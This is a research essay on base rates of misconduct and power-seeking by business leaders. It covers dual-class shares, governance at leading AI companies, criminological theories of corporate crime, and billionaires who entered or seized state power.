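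We can still learn little from these averages about leaders like Zuckerberg and Musk. In nearly 60% of the dual-class listings that Field and Lowry studied, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. Sometimes a parent company held the shares with extra votes. Aran and colleagues found no link between the chief executive's own voting power and departures, but they studied only 79 companies, which is too few to rule one out. Long tenures are also rare in the data. Adams and Ferreira found only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing.

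Average tenure also gives almost no information about what happens after misconduct. Suppose that 2% of chief executives are caught in serious misconduct, and that extra votes let each of them stay five years longer. Average tenure would rise by only a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Adams and Ferreira could not have detected such a small difference, even though none of the guilty executives would have lost the job promptly.

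No study in the review by Beneish and colleagues directly tests the effect of unequal voting shares. Research they cite suggests that founders are hard to remove, since only 29% lost their jobs after their companies misreported. That figure covers founders in general, whose authority may come from their reputation or friendships with directors as much as from their votes.

### Evidence on self-dealing and fraud

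*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2008) provides the main evidence that unequal votes lead to self-dealing. It covers about 500 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, where insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the economic rights. As the gap between the two widened, chief executives earned more and made more takeovers that reduced the company's value. Investors also valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste it.

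Overpaying for a company or accepting generous pay is usually legal, so these findings concern waste more than misconduct. They are also correlations. Adams and Ferreira point out another problem with the study, which measured the gap by dividing votes by economic rights. A founder with 60% of the votes scores two if they own 30% of the shares, but four if they own only 15%. The harm may therefore come from owning too little of the company, as Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument would predict, rather than from having too many votes.

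*Venture Fraud* provides the most direct evidence on fraud. It found that among newly listed companies with venture backing, those with unequal votes were 80% more likely to face a class action alleging deception. It also found that startups with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to begin an alleged fraud. This is consistent with the first result, though board control is not the same as unequal votes.

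Part of the 80% may reflect the kinds of companies that adopt dual-class shares. These companies tend to be larger, and the recent ones are mostly technology companies, whose share prices can fall sharply. Large size and sharp price falls both attract lawsuits. Some founders may also have won their extra votes through deception, as with founder-controlled boards.

*Corporate Fraud and the Consequences of Securities Class Action Litigation* finds that companies with weaker internal governance and fewer outside monitors face more class actions. This fits the idea that supervision deters fraud, but it does not isolate the effect of share classes. The boards of dual-class companies look much like other boards on the measures Adams and Ferreira checked, such as size and the share of outside directors.

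Research on company accounts points in the opposite direction. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, Palas and Solomon (2022), in *The Quality of Earnings Information in Dual-Class Firms*, found that dual-class companies report higher-quality earnings. A later study by Palas and colleagues found that quality rises with the gap between votes and ownership. Another, by Dayani, found that dual-class companies give investors more voluntary forecasts, especially when the news is bad. This would make sense if secure founders feel less need to hide disappointments. However, Palas and Solomon judged quality by how well current earnings persist and predict later ones, so a company that invents smooth profits could score well until someone exposes it.

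Several other studies test whether dual-class shares make a company more valuable. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth about 14% more than similar companies at the end of the year they listed, but worth less than them from about the seventh year. *Dual class shares and firm valuation* found that share prices rose when American rule changes in the 1980s made dual-class structures harder to adopt, but that banning these structures reduced research output and profitability in the long run. These findings are poor evidence about leaders' honesty, because an undiscovered fraud also makes a company look more valuable.

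### Who can remove the leaders of AI companies

The leading AI companies differ widely in who chooses the board, and so in who can remove the chief executive.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who could force the leader out |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, with more than 80% of the votes | Nobody inside the company, if he resists |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Nobody inside the company, if he resists |
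| Google | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | Alphabet's board, or Page and Brin by replacing the board |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, or the foundation by replacing it |
| Anthropic, once listed | A trust chooses most directors; the co-founders' special share decides the rest | A majority of the board, which the trust can supply |

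Directors at SpaceX or Meta could still vote to dismiss the chief executive, but he could use his votes to replace them. Google's unequal voting shares don't protect the people who run its AI work in this way. Sundar Pichai is a hired chief executive with a tiny share of the votes, and Demis Hassabis works for him. Google's founders, Page and Brin, have the final say.

A restructuring in October 2025 gave OpenAI's foundation the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. At that time nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Even when a board has the legal power to dismiss a leader, the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

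Anthropic has the most complicated rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes two special shares. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other will be created just before the public offering is complete. It will belong to a company owned by the seven co-founders and will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share pays its holder anything.

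On paper, the trust could therefore appoint directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei. He also can't use the founders' share alone. According to Lichtenberg, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders unless most of the founders agree. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

The trust's independence is harder to judge. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the trustees choose their own successors and that the trust's governing agreement was not public in early October. At that time, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May, so its appointees held only half of the occupied seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they must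 rely on the directors they choose.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees vote with them, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees will receive shares that vote on a few limited matters. Because one holder elects most of its board, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

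Anthropic's founders will also have far less of their own money at stake, relative to their votes, than Musk or Zuckerberg. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Amodei's stake at about 2%. If all seven founders have similar stakes and give away 80% of them, as they have pledged, they will keep 50.1% of the general votes with less than 3% of the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel would call them "tiny-minority" controllers, the kind they worry about most. But the founders would be reducing their stakes by giving shares to charity, which doesn't take money from other investors. The trust's majority on the board is also a check that most companies with such controllers lack.

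Few precedents show whether a trust or foundation can do this job. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given a body the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. One is Anthropic, and the others appear to be OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, both of which have had serious governance crises.

Dual-class shares don't seem to lengthen the average chief executive's tenure, but the voting rules at Meta and SpaceX mean that shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg or Musk against their will. It is much less certain whether such control makes fraud more likely. Among newly listed venture-backed companies, 8.6% faced a suit. If we took the 80% figure at face value, the share would be about 15% for those with unequal votes.

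Control probably matters more once a leader has done something seriously wrong. Shareholders of a controlled company would then have to rely on regulators or courts, as they did at Theranos, where Elizabeth Holmes gave up her voting control only when she settled with the SEC.

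## Criminological theories of crime by the powerful

Economists mostly explain fraud by what an executive stands to gain. Criminologists also ask how people come to see an illegal act as acceptable, and whether someone who breaks the rules in one part of life tends to break them in others. They study a wider range of offences, including pollution and price fixing, which often benefit the company.

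### Two early counts

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland made the first systematic count of lawbreaking by large companies. Sutherland (1945) found 547 rulings by courts and commissions against the 70 largest American industrial and commercial companies. The rulings concerned antitrust law, false advertising, labour relations, and infringement of patents, copyrights and trademarks. Every company had at least one, but only 9% of the rulings came from criminal courts.

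Sutherland's book *White Collar Crime* (1949) added other offences, including financial fraud. According to a review by the criminologist Sally Simpson, the total rose to 980 rulings over an average of 45 years per company, or 14 per company and about one every three years. Criminal courts made only 158 of them. Sutherland counted the rest as crimes because he thought business offenders differed from others in how the authorities treated them, not in what they had done. His definition is very broad and covers patent infringement even when a company honestly believes the patent is invalid.

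Three decades later, *Illegal Corporate Behavior, 1975-1976* (Clinard and Yeager, 1984) covered the 582 largest listed American companies outside banking, insurance, transport, communications and utilities. The researchers counted every action they could find that 24 federal agencies had begun or completed against these companies in 1975 and 1976. About 60% of the companies faced at least one new action. Some actions were only warnings about paperwork, so the researchers also graded each violation by seriousness. Almost half of the manufacturers had at least one violation they rated moderate or serious.

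The 60% rate over two years is far higher than any estimate of securities fraud, mainly because more than three-quarters of the actions concerned products, the environment or labour. In the financial and trade categories, which are closer to fraud, only 5% to 10% of companies had a violation. Neither count measures how often chief executives break the law. A company may have had half a dozen chief executives in 45 years, and in the two years Clinard and Yeager studied, federal courts convicted only 56 executives at all the companies and their large subsidiaries.

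### Learned habits and ready excuses

Sutherland's theory of differential association holds that people learn crime from those around them, including how to commit an offence and why it is acceptable. For example, a new manager whose colleagues fix prices may hear them call it "stabilising the market" and come to see it as part of the job, even if the manager is not unusually dishonest. Sutherland reports that Samuel Insull, an electricity magnate whom juries acquitted of fraud, supposedly could not understand why he was being prosecuted, because he had done only what other businessmen did.

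If executives learn crime from their peers, offences should cluster in certain industries. Clinard and Yeager's data fit this prediction: oil refining, car making and pharmaceuticals accounted for almost half of all violations. But companies in these industries were large and subject to many safety and environmental rules, so they could have had more violations even if their executives were no more willing to break the law.

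In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that most offenders accept society's rules and need an excuse before they can break them. They called this neutralisation and described five forms. Offenders may deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, claim that the victim deserved it, criticise their accusers or appeal to a higher loyalty. Clinard and Yeager's team heard similar defences from companies, including the claim that price fixing costs each customer very little. Sam Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments would eventually have repaid FTX's customers. This is also a denial of injury, but it doesn't show what he was thinking when he took the money.

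Neutralisation is hard to test because researchers rarely know what an executive was thinking before the offence. *CEO Wrongdoing* (Schnatterly, Gangloff and Tuschke, 2018) reviewed 54 articles on misconduct by American chief executives. One of these, by Troy, Smith and Domino, found that chief executives who were younger, had less varied experience or lacked a business degree were more likely to rationalise fraud. But these traits are at best indirect signs of how easily someone makes excuses, and some older studies linked business education to more fraud.

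### Pressure and opportunity

Donald Cressey, who studied under Sutherland, interviewed prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. His work led to the "fraud triangle", the theory that fraud is most likely when someone has a pressing reason to cheat, a chance to do so without getting caught, and a way to justify it. Auditors still use it. All three conditions are present when, for example, a chief executive is about to breach the terms of a loan, can dismiss the finance chief who is the only person checking the accounts, and decides that booking next month's sales early will do no harm because the money is coming anyway.

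One study in the review tested the fraud triangle's prediction that pressure and opportunity reinforce each other, and its results fit. Ndofor, Wesley and Priem found more false reporting in complex industries, where outsiders find it harder to see what a company is doing. The link between complexity and false reporting was weaker where boards monitored management aggressively and stronger where chief executives held more stock options, which can put pressure on them.

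The weakness of the triangle is that almost any finding fits one of its sides. For example, long-serving directors could reduce opportunity because they know the company well, or increase it because they have become the chief executive's friends. Schnatterly and colleagues found evidence for both.

The sociologist Robert Merton proposed strain theory in 1938, which holds that people feel pressure to cheat when they share society's goals but can't reach them by legitimate means. A rich chief executive can feel this strain too, if investors expect more than the company can honestly deliver.

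Harris and Bromiley tested this idea and found more misconduct at companies that performed worse than their peers. But they and a team led by Yuri Mishina also found misconduct at companies that performed well. In Mishina's study, pressure to meet shareholders' expectations led to lawbreaking only at prominent companies. Strain theory can explain both results if the pressure comes from the gap between performance and expectations. However, researchers must measure expectations before the misconduct occurs, or they could attribute every offence to strain.

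### Leaders who control more than they are controlled

Charles Tittle's control balance theory, published in 1995, concerns power more directly, comparing how much control people exercise with how much others exercise over them. If we score both from 1 to 10, a founder with scores of 8 and 2 has a ratio of 4, a control surplus. A junior employee with scores of 2 and 8 has a ratio of 0.25, a control deficit. Tittle expected the least wrongdoing from people with a ratio near 1.

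He also expected the kind of wrongdoing to depend on the ratio. People with a deficit may steal or vandalise to regain some control. People with a surplus have better opportunities and less to fear from others, so they tend to exploit them, for example by fixing prices or endangering workers to save money. A chief executive who holds most of the votes has a large surplus over shareholders, but not necessarily over regulators or lenders.

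In *Control Balance and Exploitative Corporate Crime*, Piquero and Piquero (2006) asked 87 business students how much control they had over their lives and work. The students then read about a manager who orders a newly hired employee to inflate sales figures, and imagined themselves as the manager. Students with a control surplus were more inclined to exploit the employee, but a control deficit was not linked to that inclination. This held for control in general and for control at work. But the researchers did not assign control at random, so another trait, such as ambition, could explain both the surplus and the willingness to exploit someone.

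Hunt and Topalli (2019), in *To Control or Be Controlled*, studied real offences instead. A financial services company gave them its files on 445 investigations that had confirmed wrongdoing by sales staff over eight years. They assumed that experienced staff and those working from home had more control than new staff and those working at headquarters. As the theory predicts, they found that a surplus of control was linked to some exploitative offences and a deficit to some of the others. But everyone in the files had offended, so the study can't show that a surplus makes people more likely to offend. Staff also learn how the company's systems work over time, and that knowledge, rather than control, could explain the type of offence they commit.

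### What managers say they would do

In the more elaborate scenario experiments, called factorial surveys, researchers vary the details of a story and ask people how likely they would be to act illegally. One manager might read that a supervisor ordered the offence, and another that the employee thought of it alone. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the answers shows the effect of that detail.

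*Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime* (2002), by Simpson and Nicole Leeper Piquero, used this method with managers and managers in training. Participants were more willing to offend if a supervisor ordered it or if it would help the company gain on its competitors, and less willing if the company had a working compliance programme or if they thought the act highly immoral. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* surveyed two groups of managers in a similar way and found that credible legal penalties were among the strongest deterrents to environmental offences.

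These results support the theories that attribute crime to the workplace. They may not apply as well to chief executives, who give the orders and decide how seriously the company takes compliance. Participants also say what they would do with no money or job at stake, and some probably understate their willingness to break the law. That bias affects estimates of how many managers would offend more than it affects comparisons between versions of a story.

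### Does dishonesty carry over from one part of life to another?

The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in 1990 that a single trait, low self-control, explains most crime. People with little self-control take what they want now and ignore the consequences. If so, people who drive drunk or cheat on a spouse should also be more likely to falsify accounts. Theorists who stress opportunity expect less consistency. In their view, an executive may be honest at home but dishonest at work because the two offer different rewards and risks.

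Schoepfer, Piquero and Langton (2013), in *Low self-control versus the desire-for-control*, report mixed results from tests of whether low self-control explains white-collar crime, and examine the desire for control as a rival explanation. Simpson and Piquero found no link between signs of low self-control in managers and their willingness to offend. This may be partly because very impulsive people seldom become managers, which leaves little variation to study. But dishonesty could still carry over for reasons other than low self-control, and two studies of real executives suggest that it does.

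Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, searched for executives' legal records, which ranged from traffic violations to drug charges and domestic violence. In a 2011 draft, they compared 110 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud with 110 similar companies. At the start of the fraud, 20% of the chief executives at the accused companies had a record, compared with 5% at the others.

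A bad culture, rather than an executive's character, might lead a company both to hire people with records and to commit fraud. The draft therefore also compared the chief executive and finance chief within each of 75 accused companies. Executives with a record were significantly more likely to be the ones the SEC named, and company culture can't explain the difference because both executives worked at the same company.

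The same research supports the view that situations matter. Chief executives who owned luxury goods, such as boats or cars worth more than $75,000, were no more likely than other chief executives to commit fraud themselves. But the longer they stayed in the job, the more likely other insiders were to commit fraud and the more unintentional errors appeared in the accounts. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to looser supervision. They acknowledge that their samples are small, because background checks are expensive, and include only frauds that the SEC pursued.

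In 2015, hackers published data they had stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the site's paying users to professionals by name and billing address. The table compares how common paying users were among people accused of misconduct and among similar people who were not accused.

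| People accused of misconduct | Paying users among them | Comparison group | Paying users among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | 2.9% | Officers with few or no complaints | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers | 3.3% | Advisers at the same firms | 1.4% |
| 613 defendants in SEC lawsuits | 4.1% | Financial advisers in the same counties | 2.3% |

The researchers also looked at whether listed companies had faced a class action or misstated their accounts between 2008 and 2014. In an average year, 5.6% of companies had. The chance was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about double, if the chief executive or finance chief was a paying user. The leak came after this period, so it could not have prompted the lawsuits. Use of the site by other senior executives had no such link, which suggests that a company's general culture was not responsible.

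The finding is based on 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs, under 2% of each group, so even a doubled risk would explain only about 3% of all the companies' infractions. Most people who have affairs don't pay for such a site, and a class action or misstatement doesn't prove that an executive lied. Griffin and colleagues also can't rule out that companies already prone to misconduct choose such executives.

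The two studies suggest that dishonesty carries over, but only moderately. If an estimated 8% of large companies are committing accounting fraud in a given year, and a legal record is four times as common among chief executives of fraudulent companies, as in the draft, then learning of a record raises the chance of fraud to about 26%. Accounting Today's *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud* gives a smaller effect from the same research, with fraud about 120% more likely under a chief executive with a record, which would put the chance at about 16%. Either way, most chief executives with a record would not be running a fraudulent company, and a clean record would lower the chance only from 8% to about 7%.

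Neither study shows that low self-control is the trait that carries over. Speeding may be impulsive, but a secret affair takes planning, so a general willingness to deceive would explain the second study's results at least as well. Neither study measured anything about political power.

### What the theories predict for AI companies

The theories make different predictions about AI companies, and some of these are specific enough to fail.

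| Theory | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned definitions | Several companies commit the same kind of offence, as leaders and staff copy each other | Offences don't spread, even where staff often move between companies |
| Fraud triangle | Deception is most common where money is short and outsiders can't check claims | It is just as common at secure, closely audited companies |
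| Neutralisation | Leaders who break a rule first persuade themselves that it doesn't apply to them | Private messages in proven cases contain no excuses from before the act |
| Strain | Misconduct rises when results fall behind investors' expectations | It is just as common when results beat expectations |
| Control balance | Leaders whom nobody can remove exploit others more often | Leaders whom a board can easily remove do so just as often |
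| Low self-control | Leaders with a history of reckless conduct deceive more often | That history predicts nothing about their conduct at work |
| Opportunity | The same leader behaves better under closer supervision | Conduct stays the same when supervision changes |

Neutralisation is a particular concern at companies whose leaders see their work as vital to humanity. A leader who believes that a rival would build dangerous AI might hide a failed safety test to avoid falling behind, and justify it by appealing to a higher loyalty. But an honest leader may hold the same belief, and it may be true, so expressing it is very weak evidence of misconduct. An internal message in which a leader uses it to justify a specific deception would be much stronger evidence.

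Some of the theories rank the companies' risk of misconduct differently. Control balance theory suggests more risk at SpaceX and Meta, where shareholders can't remove the chief executive. Strain theory suggests more at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to raise new capital depends on investors' expectations, although SpaceX's AI business is costly too. Five companies are far too few to show which theory is right, especially if misconduct is rare and takes years to surface.

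Changes within a company over time may be more informative. For example, opportunity theories predict that leaders will deceive regulators and the public less about safety once the outside auditors promised under the White House accord start work. But the auditors will also uncover deceptions that would have stayed hidden, so the number of known cases could rise at first even if leaders are deceiving people less.

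## Business tycoons who turned fortunes into state power

Some business leaders gain power over a state as well as a company. Most begin lawfully, by running for office or accepting an appointment. Some then abuse the office, and a very few try to take or keep power unlawfully. Political scientists have good data only on how many seek and hold office.

### How many billionaires enter politics

*Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) is the broadest count of billionaires in politics. The researchers started from Forbes's 2017 list of billionaires, as they explain in Good Authority, and looked for any formal post that each of 2,072 people had sought or held, from a seat in a regional legislature to a presidency. They excluded informal roles, such as advising a campaign, and the 37 people who had worked in politics before they became rich.

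They found that 242 of the billionaires, or 11.7%, had sought or held office, and all but eight of these had held at least one post. The rate was about 29% in autocracies and 5% in democracies. By these figures, autocracies had a little over a quarter of the billionaires but about 70% of the billionaire politicians.

Many of the posts carry little power. Billionaires entered politics at a higher rate in China than in any other country with many billionaires, but almost all of China's billionaire politicians sit in two national bodies that approve what the Communist Party has already decided. Krcmaric and colleagues suspect that rich people in autocracies often take office to protect their wealth, by making useful contacts or showing loyalty to the ruler.

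Among American billionaires the rate was only 3.7%. The paper cites a survey of Americans in law, business, education and community activism, in which fewer than 4% of those who had considered running for office did so. American billionaires as a whole therefore enter politics about as often as professionals who have considered running. The 3.7% may now be too low, since President Trump chose several billionaires for senior posts in his second administration. It also leaves out influence without office. Billionaires in democracies can fund candidates, own newspapers and lobby officials, which may be why fewer of them run.

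Billionaires who ran in direct elections won 158 of 198, or 80%. This figure overstates the power of money because it counts every election separately, so someone who holds a safe seat for five terms adds five wins. Billionaires can also wait for a contest they expect to win. Even so, Rick Caruso spent more than $100 million of his own money on the 2022 race for mayor of Los Angeles and lost.

At least eight of the 2,072, or about one in 260, have led a national government. They are Andrej Babiš, Silvio Berlusconi, Bidzina Ivanishvili, Najib Mikati of Lebanon, Sebastián Piñera of Chile, Thaksin Shinawatra, a member of Qatar's Al Thani family, and Donald Trump. All eight first took office through an election or an appointment. Whether Trump later tried to stay in office unlawfully is disputed. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 with conspiring to overturn his 2020 election defeat. He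 denied the accusation, and they dropped the case without a trial after he won in 2024.

The study did not record what billionaires did with their power, so it gives no rate of abuse.

### Why businesspeople run and what they gain

About a third of the world's members of parliament come from the private sector, according to Szakonyi's *Politics for Profit*.

Businesspeople may run for office because they don't trust the politicians they could lobby. Suppose a factory owner pays for a candidate's campaign and expects a favourable tax law in return. If the press is free and government is open, a politician who breaks promises will suffer for it, so the owner can rely on lobbying. If not, the owner may prefer to hold the office personally. Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, whose work Krcmaric and colleagues discuss, tested this idea on elections for governor in Russia. Businesspeople ran more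 often in regions with less media freedom and less open government. But where those institutions were weak and the office was especially lucrative, professional politicians tended to crowd them out.

Szakonyi points out in *Renting Elected Office* that a company also needs enough money to fight an election. In his later book, he adds that businesspeople are more likely to run when their companies face strong competition and political parties are weak.

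Szakonyi (2018), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, measured what companies gain when one of their directors wins a seat in a Russian regional legislature. Directors of thriving companies may be more likely to win, so he focused on close races from 2004 to 2013. Directors who narrowly win or lose probably run similar companies, so any later difference between the companies is likely to come from the seat itself. Among 2,703 companies, a win raised revenue by 60% and profitability by 15% over one term.

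The companies gained through better access to officials. Some of that access may have been corrupt and some merely useful, such as knowing whom to call about a delayed permit. The result applies to regional politics in one country with weak institutions. It concerns private profit, not control of the state.

### Elections won with a personal party

Berlusconi, Thaksin and Babiš each founded a party and led it to victory in a national election.

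Berlusconi made his first fortune in property, then built Italy's largest private television group. Corruption investigations had wrecked the country's governing parties by the time he launched Forza Italia in January 1994. His employees helped organise the party, his channels promoted it, and he won the election that March. He served as prime minister three times, for about nine years in all.

Silvio Berlusconi's critics said he bent the state to his own interests. In 2002 he publicly attacked two journalists and a comedian, and the state broadcaster dropped their programmes. His governments passed two laws to suspend his criminal trials while he held office, but the Constitutional Court struck both down. He said politically motivated prosecutors were persecuting him. He left office after losing an election in 2006, and again in 2011 after losing his majority during a debt crisis. In 2013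 Italy's highest court upheld his conviction for tax fraud at his media company, and the Senate expelled him.

Thaksin made his money in telecommunications and founded his party in 1998. He became prime minister in 2001 and won again by a landslide in 2005. According to Kalyanpur's *The Price of Power*, his government included 13 of Thailand's 100 richest people. Poorer voters valued his national healthcare scheme. His opponents accused him of intimidating the press and putting allies in agencies meant to be independent. In 2006 his family sold its telecommunications company, Shin Corp, without paying tax on the sale, which set off large protests. The army overthrew him that September.

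Associated Press' *Thailand's Thaksin released from prison after serving 8 months* (2026) describes the charges against Thaksin, which included using his position to benefit his own businesses and illegally approving a state lottery. Courts convicted him in his absence. He called the cases political persecution and stayed abroad until 2023. The king cut his eight-year sentence to one year, and Thaksin spent the first months in a hospital suite. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent him to prison.

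Thaksin Shinawatra left prison in May 2026, and a royal pardon ended his sentence in June (Saksornchai, *Former Thai prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra freed early from parole*, 2026). In December an appeals court upheld his acquittal on a separate charge of insulting the monarchy (Xinhua, *Thai appeals court upholds former PM Thaksin's acquittal in royal insult case*, 2026). He still faces a tax bill of about 17.5 billion baht (about $500 million) over the Shin Corp sale. The Thai news site ThaiPublica reported in October 2026 that the revenue department had found only 209 million baht of assets and wanted him declared bankrupt. His party had its worst result ever in the February 2026 election but joined the governing coalition (Hairsine, *Former Thai Prime Minister Thaksin let out of prison early*, 2026).

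Babiš is the only one of the three in office now. He founded Agrofert, a farming, food and chemicals group, in 1993, and later funded a new party, ANO, with his own money. He also bought two of the main Czech newspapers, which he has since sold. He was prime minister from 2017 to 2021, left after losing an election, and returned in December 2025 after winning one.

The main complaint against Babiš is that he helps decide how the Czech government and the European Union spend money while his company, Agrofert, receives some of it. Agrofert received about $80 million in Czech and EU subsidies in 2024. During his first term he put the company into two trusts, but an EU audit found that he still had a conflict of interest. In early 2026 he moved it to a new trust under an independent administrator. Flemr reports in *Businessman or politician?* that the administrator will run it only while Babiš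 is in government. Three of his children will then take over, and they could in theory put him back in charge.

In July the European Public Prosecutor's Office opened a criminal investigation connected with Agrofert, but it has not indicted anyone (Sybera, 2026, *EU opens financial misconduct probe into Czech PM Babiš*). In September the European Commission said the new trust was not sufficient and halted some payments (Reuters, *Czech billionaire PM Babis under scrutiny again as EU halts payments*). Babiš replied that he doesn't own Agrofert or benefit from it.

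Czech prosecutors separately accuse him of disguising a farm as a small business in 2007 to obtain an EU subsidy. A trial court acquitted him twice, and a higher court overturned both acquittals. In early 2026, parliament refused to lift his immunity, which protects him from another trial. He calls the case politically motivated.

### Control from behind the government

Ivanishvili and Vladimir Plahotniuc are best known for allegedly holding power without leading the government, which is harder to prove than winning an election.

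Ivanishvili made billions in Russian metals and banking in the 1990s. When he entered Georgian politics in 2011, his fortune equalled more than a third of the country's annual output. He funded a new coalition, Georgian Dream, which won the 2012 election and led to Georgia's first peaceful transfer of power through an election. He resigned as prime minister after about a year. His opponents say he has run the country ever since through loyal ministers, some of whom used to work for his companies. Georgian Dream denies this, although he later chaired the party and became its honorary chairman in 2023.

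The disputes became more serious in 2024, when Georgian Dream passed a law that forces many foreign-funded media outlets and civic groups to register as serving foreign interests. The party then claimed victory in an October election. The opposition called the election rigged and international observers reported pressure on voters, but the party says it was fair. In December the United States imposed sanctions on Ivanishvili based on its government's judgement, rather than a court's, that he had undermined Georgian democracy.

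Plahotniuc, a Moldovan businessman, owned several national television channels and led the Democratic Party. The party won only 19 of 101 parliamentary seats in 2014, but it led the government from 2016 after members of other parties changed sides. Opponents said he had used bribes and threats to win them over and that he controlled judges and prosecutors. He denied the accusations.

In June 2019, after another election, two rival parties formed a majority and chose a new prime minister. The Constitutional Court declared this invalid, and Plahotniuc's government stayed in office. Moldova had two competing governments for about a week. Russia, the European Union and the United States backed the new government. Plahotniuc's party then gave up power, he fled, and the court withdrew its rulings.

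Greece arrested Plahotniuc in 2025 and sent him back to Moldova. In April 2026 a court sentenced him to 19 years in prison for his part in a huge bank fraud. He says that politicians dictated the case, according to Timpul.md's *Dosarul „Frauda bancară”* (2026). Both sides have appealed, with prosecutors now seeking 25 years and the defence a new trial, according to Popa's *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”* (2026). The conviction concerns stolen money and doesn't establish that he captured the state.

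### Prigozhin's mutiny

Heads of companies hardly ever use force against a government, but Yevgeny Prigozhin did in Russia in June 2023. He had grown rich on state catering contracts and ran Wagner, a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Wagner did not depend mainly on his fortune. President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the Russian state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

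Prigozhin had quarrelled with the defence ministry for months over ammunition and strategy. That June, the ministry told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his control of them. On the night of 23 June he sent his men into Russia. They occupied a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow. He stopped the advance within about a day, after the president of Belarus arranged a deal.

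Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin. Putin called the mutiny treason, but prosecutors dropped the charges under the deal. Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash. Western officials suspected the Kremlin of killing him, which it denied. Wagner did not survive as an independent force.

He came closer to seizing power by force than any other company head in recent times, and he had advantages that few others have. He commanded thousands of experienced fighters with tanks, and the state had paid for them. Even so, no large army unit openly joined him.

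### Seeking office, abusing it and seizing it

A base rate has to keep these outcomes apart.

| Person | How he gained power | Evidence of abuse | Attempt to take or keep power unlawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlusconi | Won elections | Final conviction for tax fraud in his business; court struck down his immunity laws | None; left after losing an election or his majority |
| Thaksin | Won elections | Convicted of using office to benefit his businesses; he alleged persecution | None established; the army overthrew him |
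| Babiš | Won elections | EU audit found a conflict of interest; criminal cases unresolved; he denies wrongdoing | None; left after losing an election |
| Ivanishvili | Won an election, then allegedly ruled through his party | American sanctions, but no court finding; his party denies the accusations | Opponents call the 2024 election rigged; his party denies it |
| Plahotniuc | Led a party that gained members from its rivals | Convicted of bank fraud, under appeal; he denies it | His government stayed for a week after losing its majority, relying on a court ruling |
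| Prigozhin | Ran a private army, mostly at state expense | Not applicable, as he held no office | Armed mutiny; prosecutors dropped the charges |

We can't calculate a rate from these six cases, because all six men are famous for having gained unusual power. Nearly nine in ten billionaires in the Forbes sample had not sought office after becoming rich. Other tycoons challenged a government and lost. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest person in Russia when he fell out with Putin's government, which arrested him in 2003. He spent a decade in prison and came out with a tiny fraction of his fortune.

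The Forbes sample leaves out people like Khodorkovsky, who were no longer billionaires by 2017, so it understates how often rich people fail in politics. It also leaves out rulers such as Putin, whose wealth is inseparable from their power. The second omission sensibly excludes people who grew rich through politics, but it could also exclude a tycoon who had captured a state completely.

Institutions were weak in several of the six cases. Italy's main parties had just collapsed when Berlusconi ran, Moldova's highest court sided with a government that had lost its majority, and Russia had allowed a businessman to command an army. The Czech Republic is the clearest exception, and Babiš left office there when he lost. These cases alone prove little, because most countries with weak institutions are not run by a tycoon, and a tycoon may have caused some of the weakness. But Krcmaric and colleagues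 also studied countries without billionaire politicians, and Gehlbach and colleagues compared regions within Russia. Both found that rich people enter politics more often where institutions are weak.

The size of the fortune relative to the country's economy matters too. Ivanishvili could outspend every rival in Georgia. The largest American fortune equals only a few per cent of the United States' annual output, so an American tycoon would need much more than money to control the state.

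## The record of AI company leaders so far

A jury has found that Elon Musk misled investors, and several former colleagues have testified that Sam Altman was dishonest. Mark Zuckerberg has a long history of disputes with regulators. Much less is public about how Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai treat their boards and colleagues, partly because no opposing lawyers have questioned their colleagues in court, as Musk's lawyers questioned Altman's.

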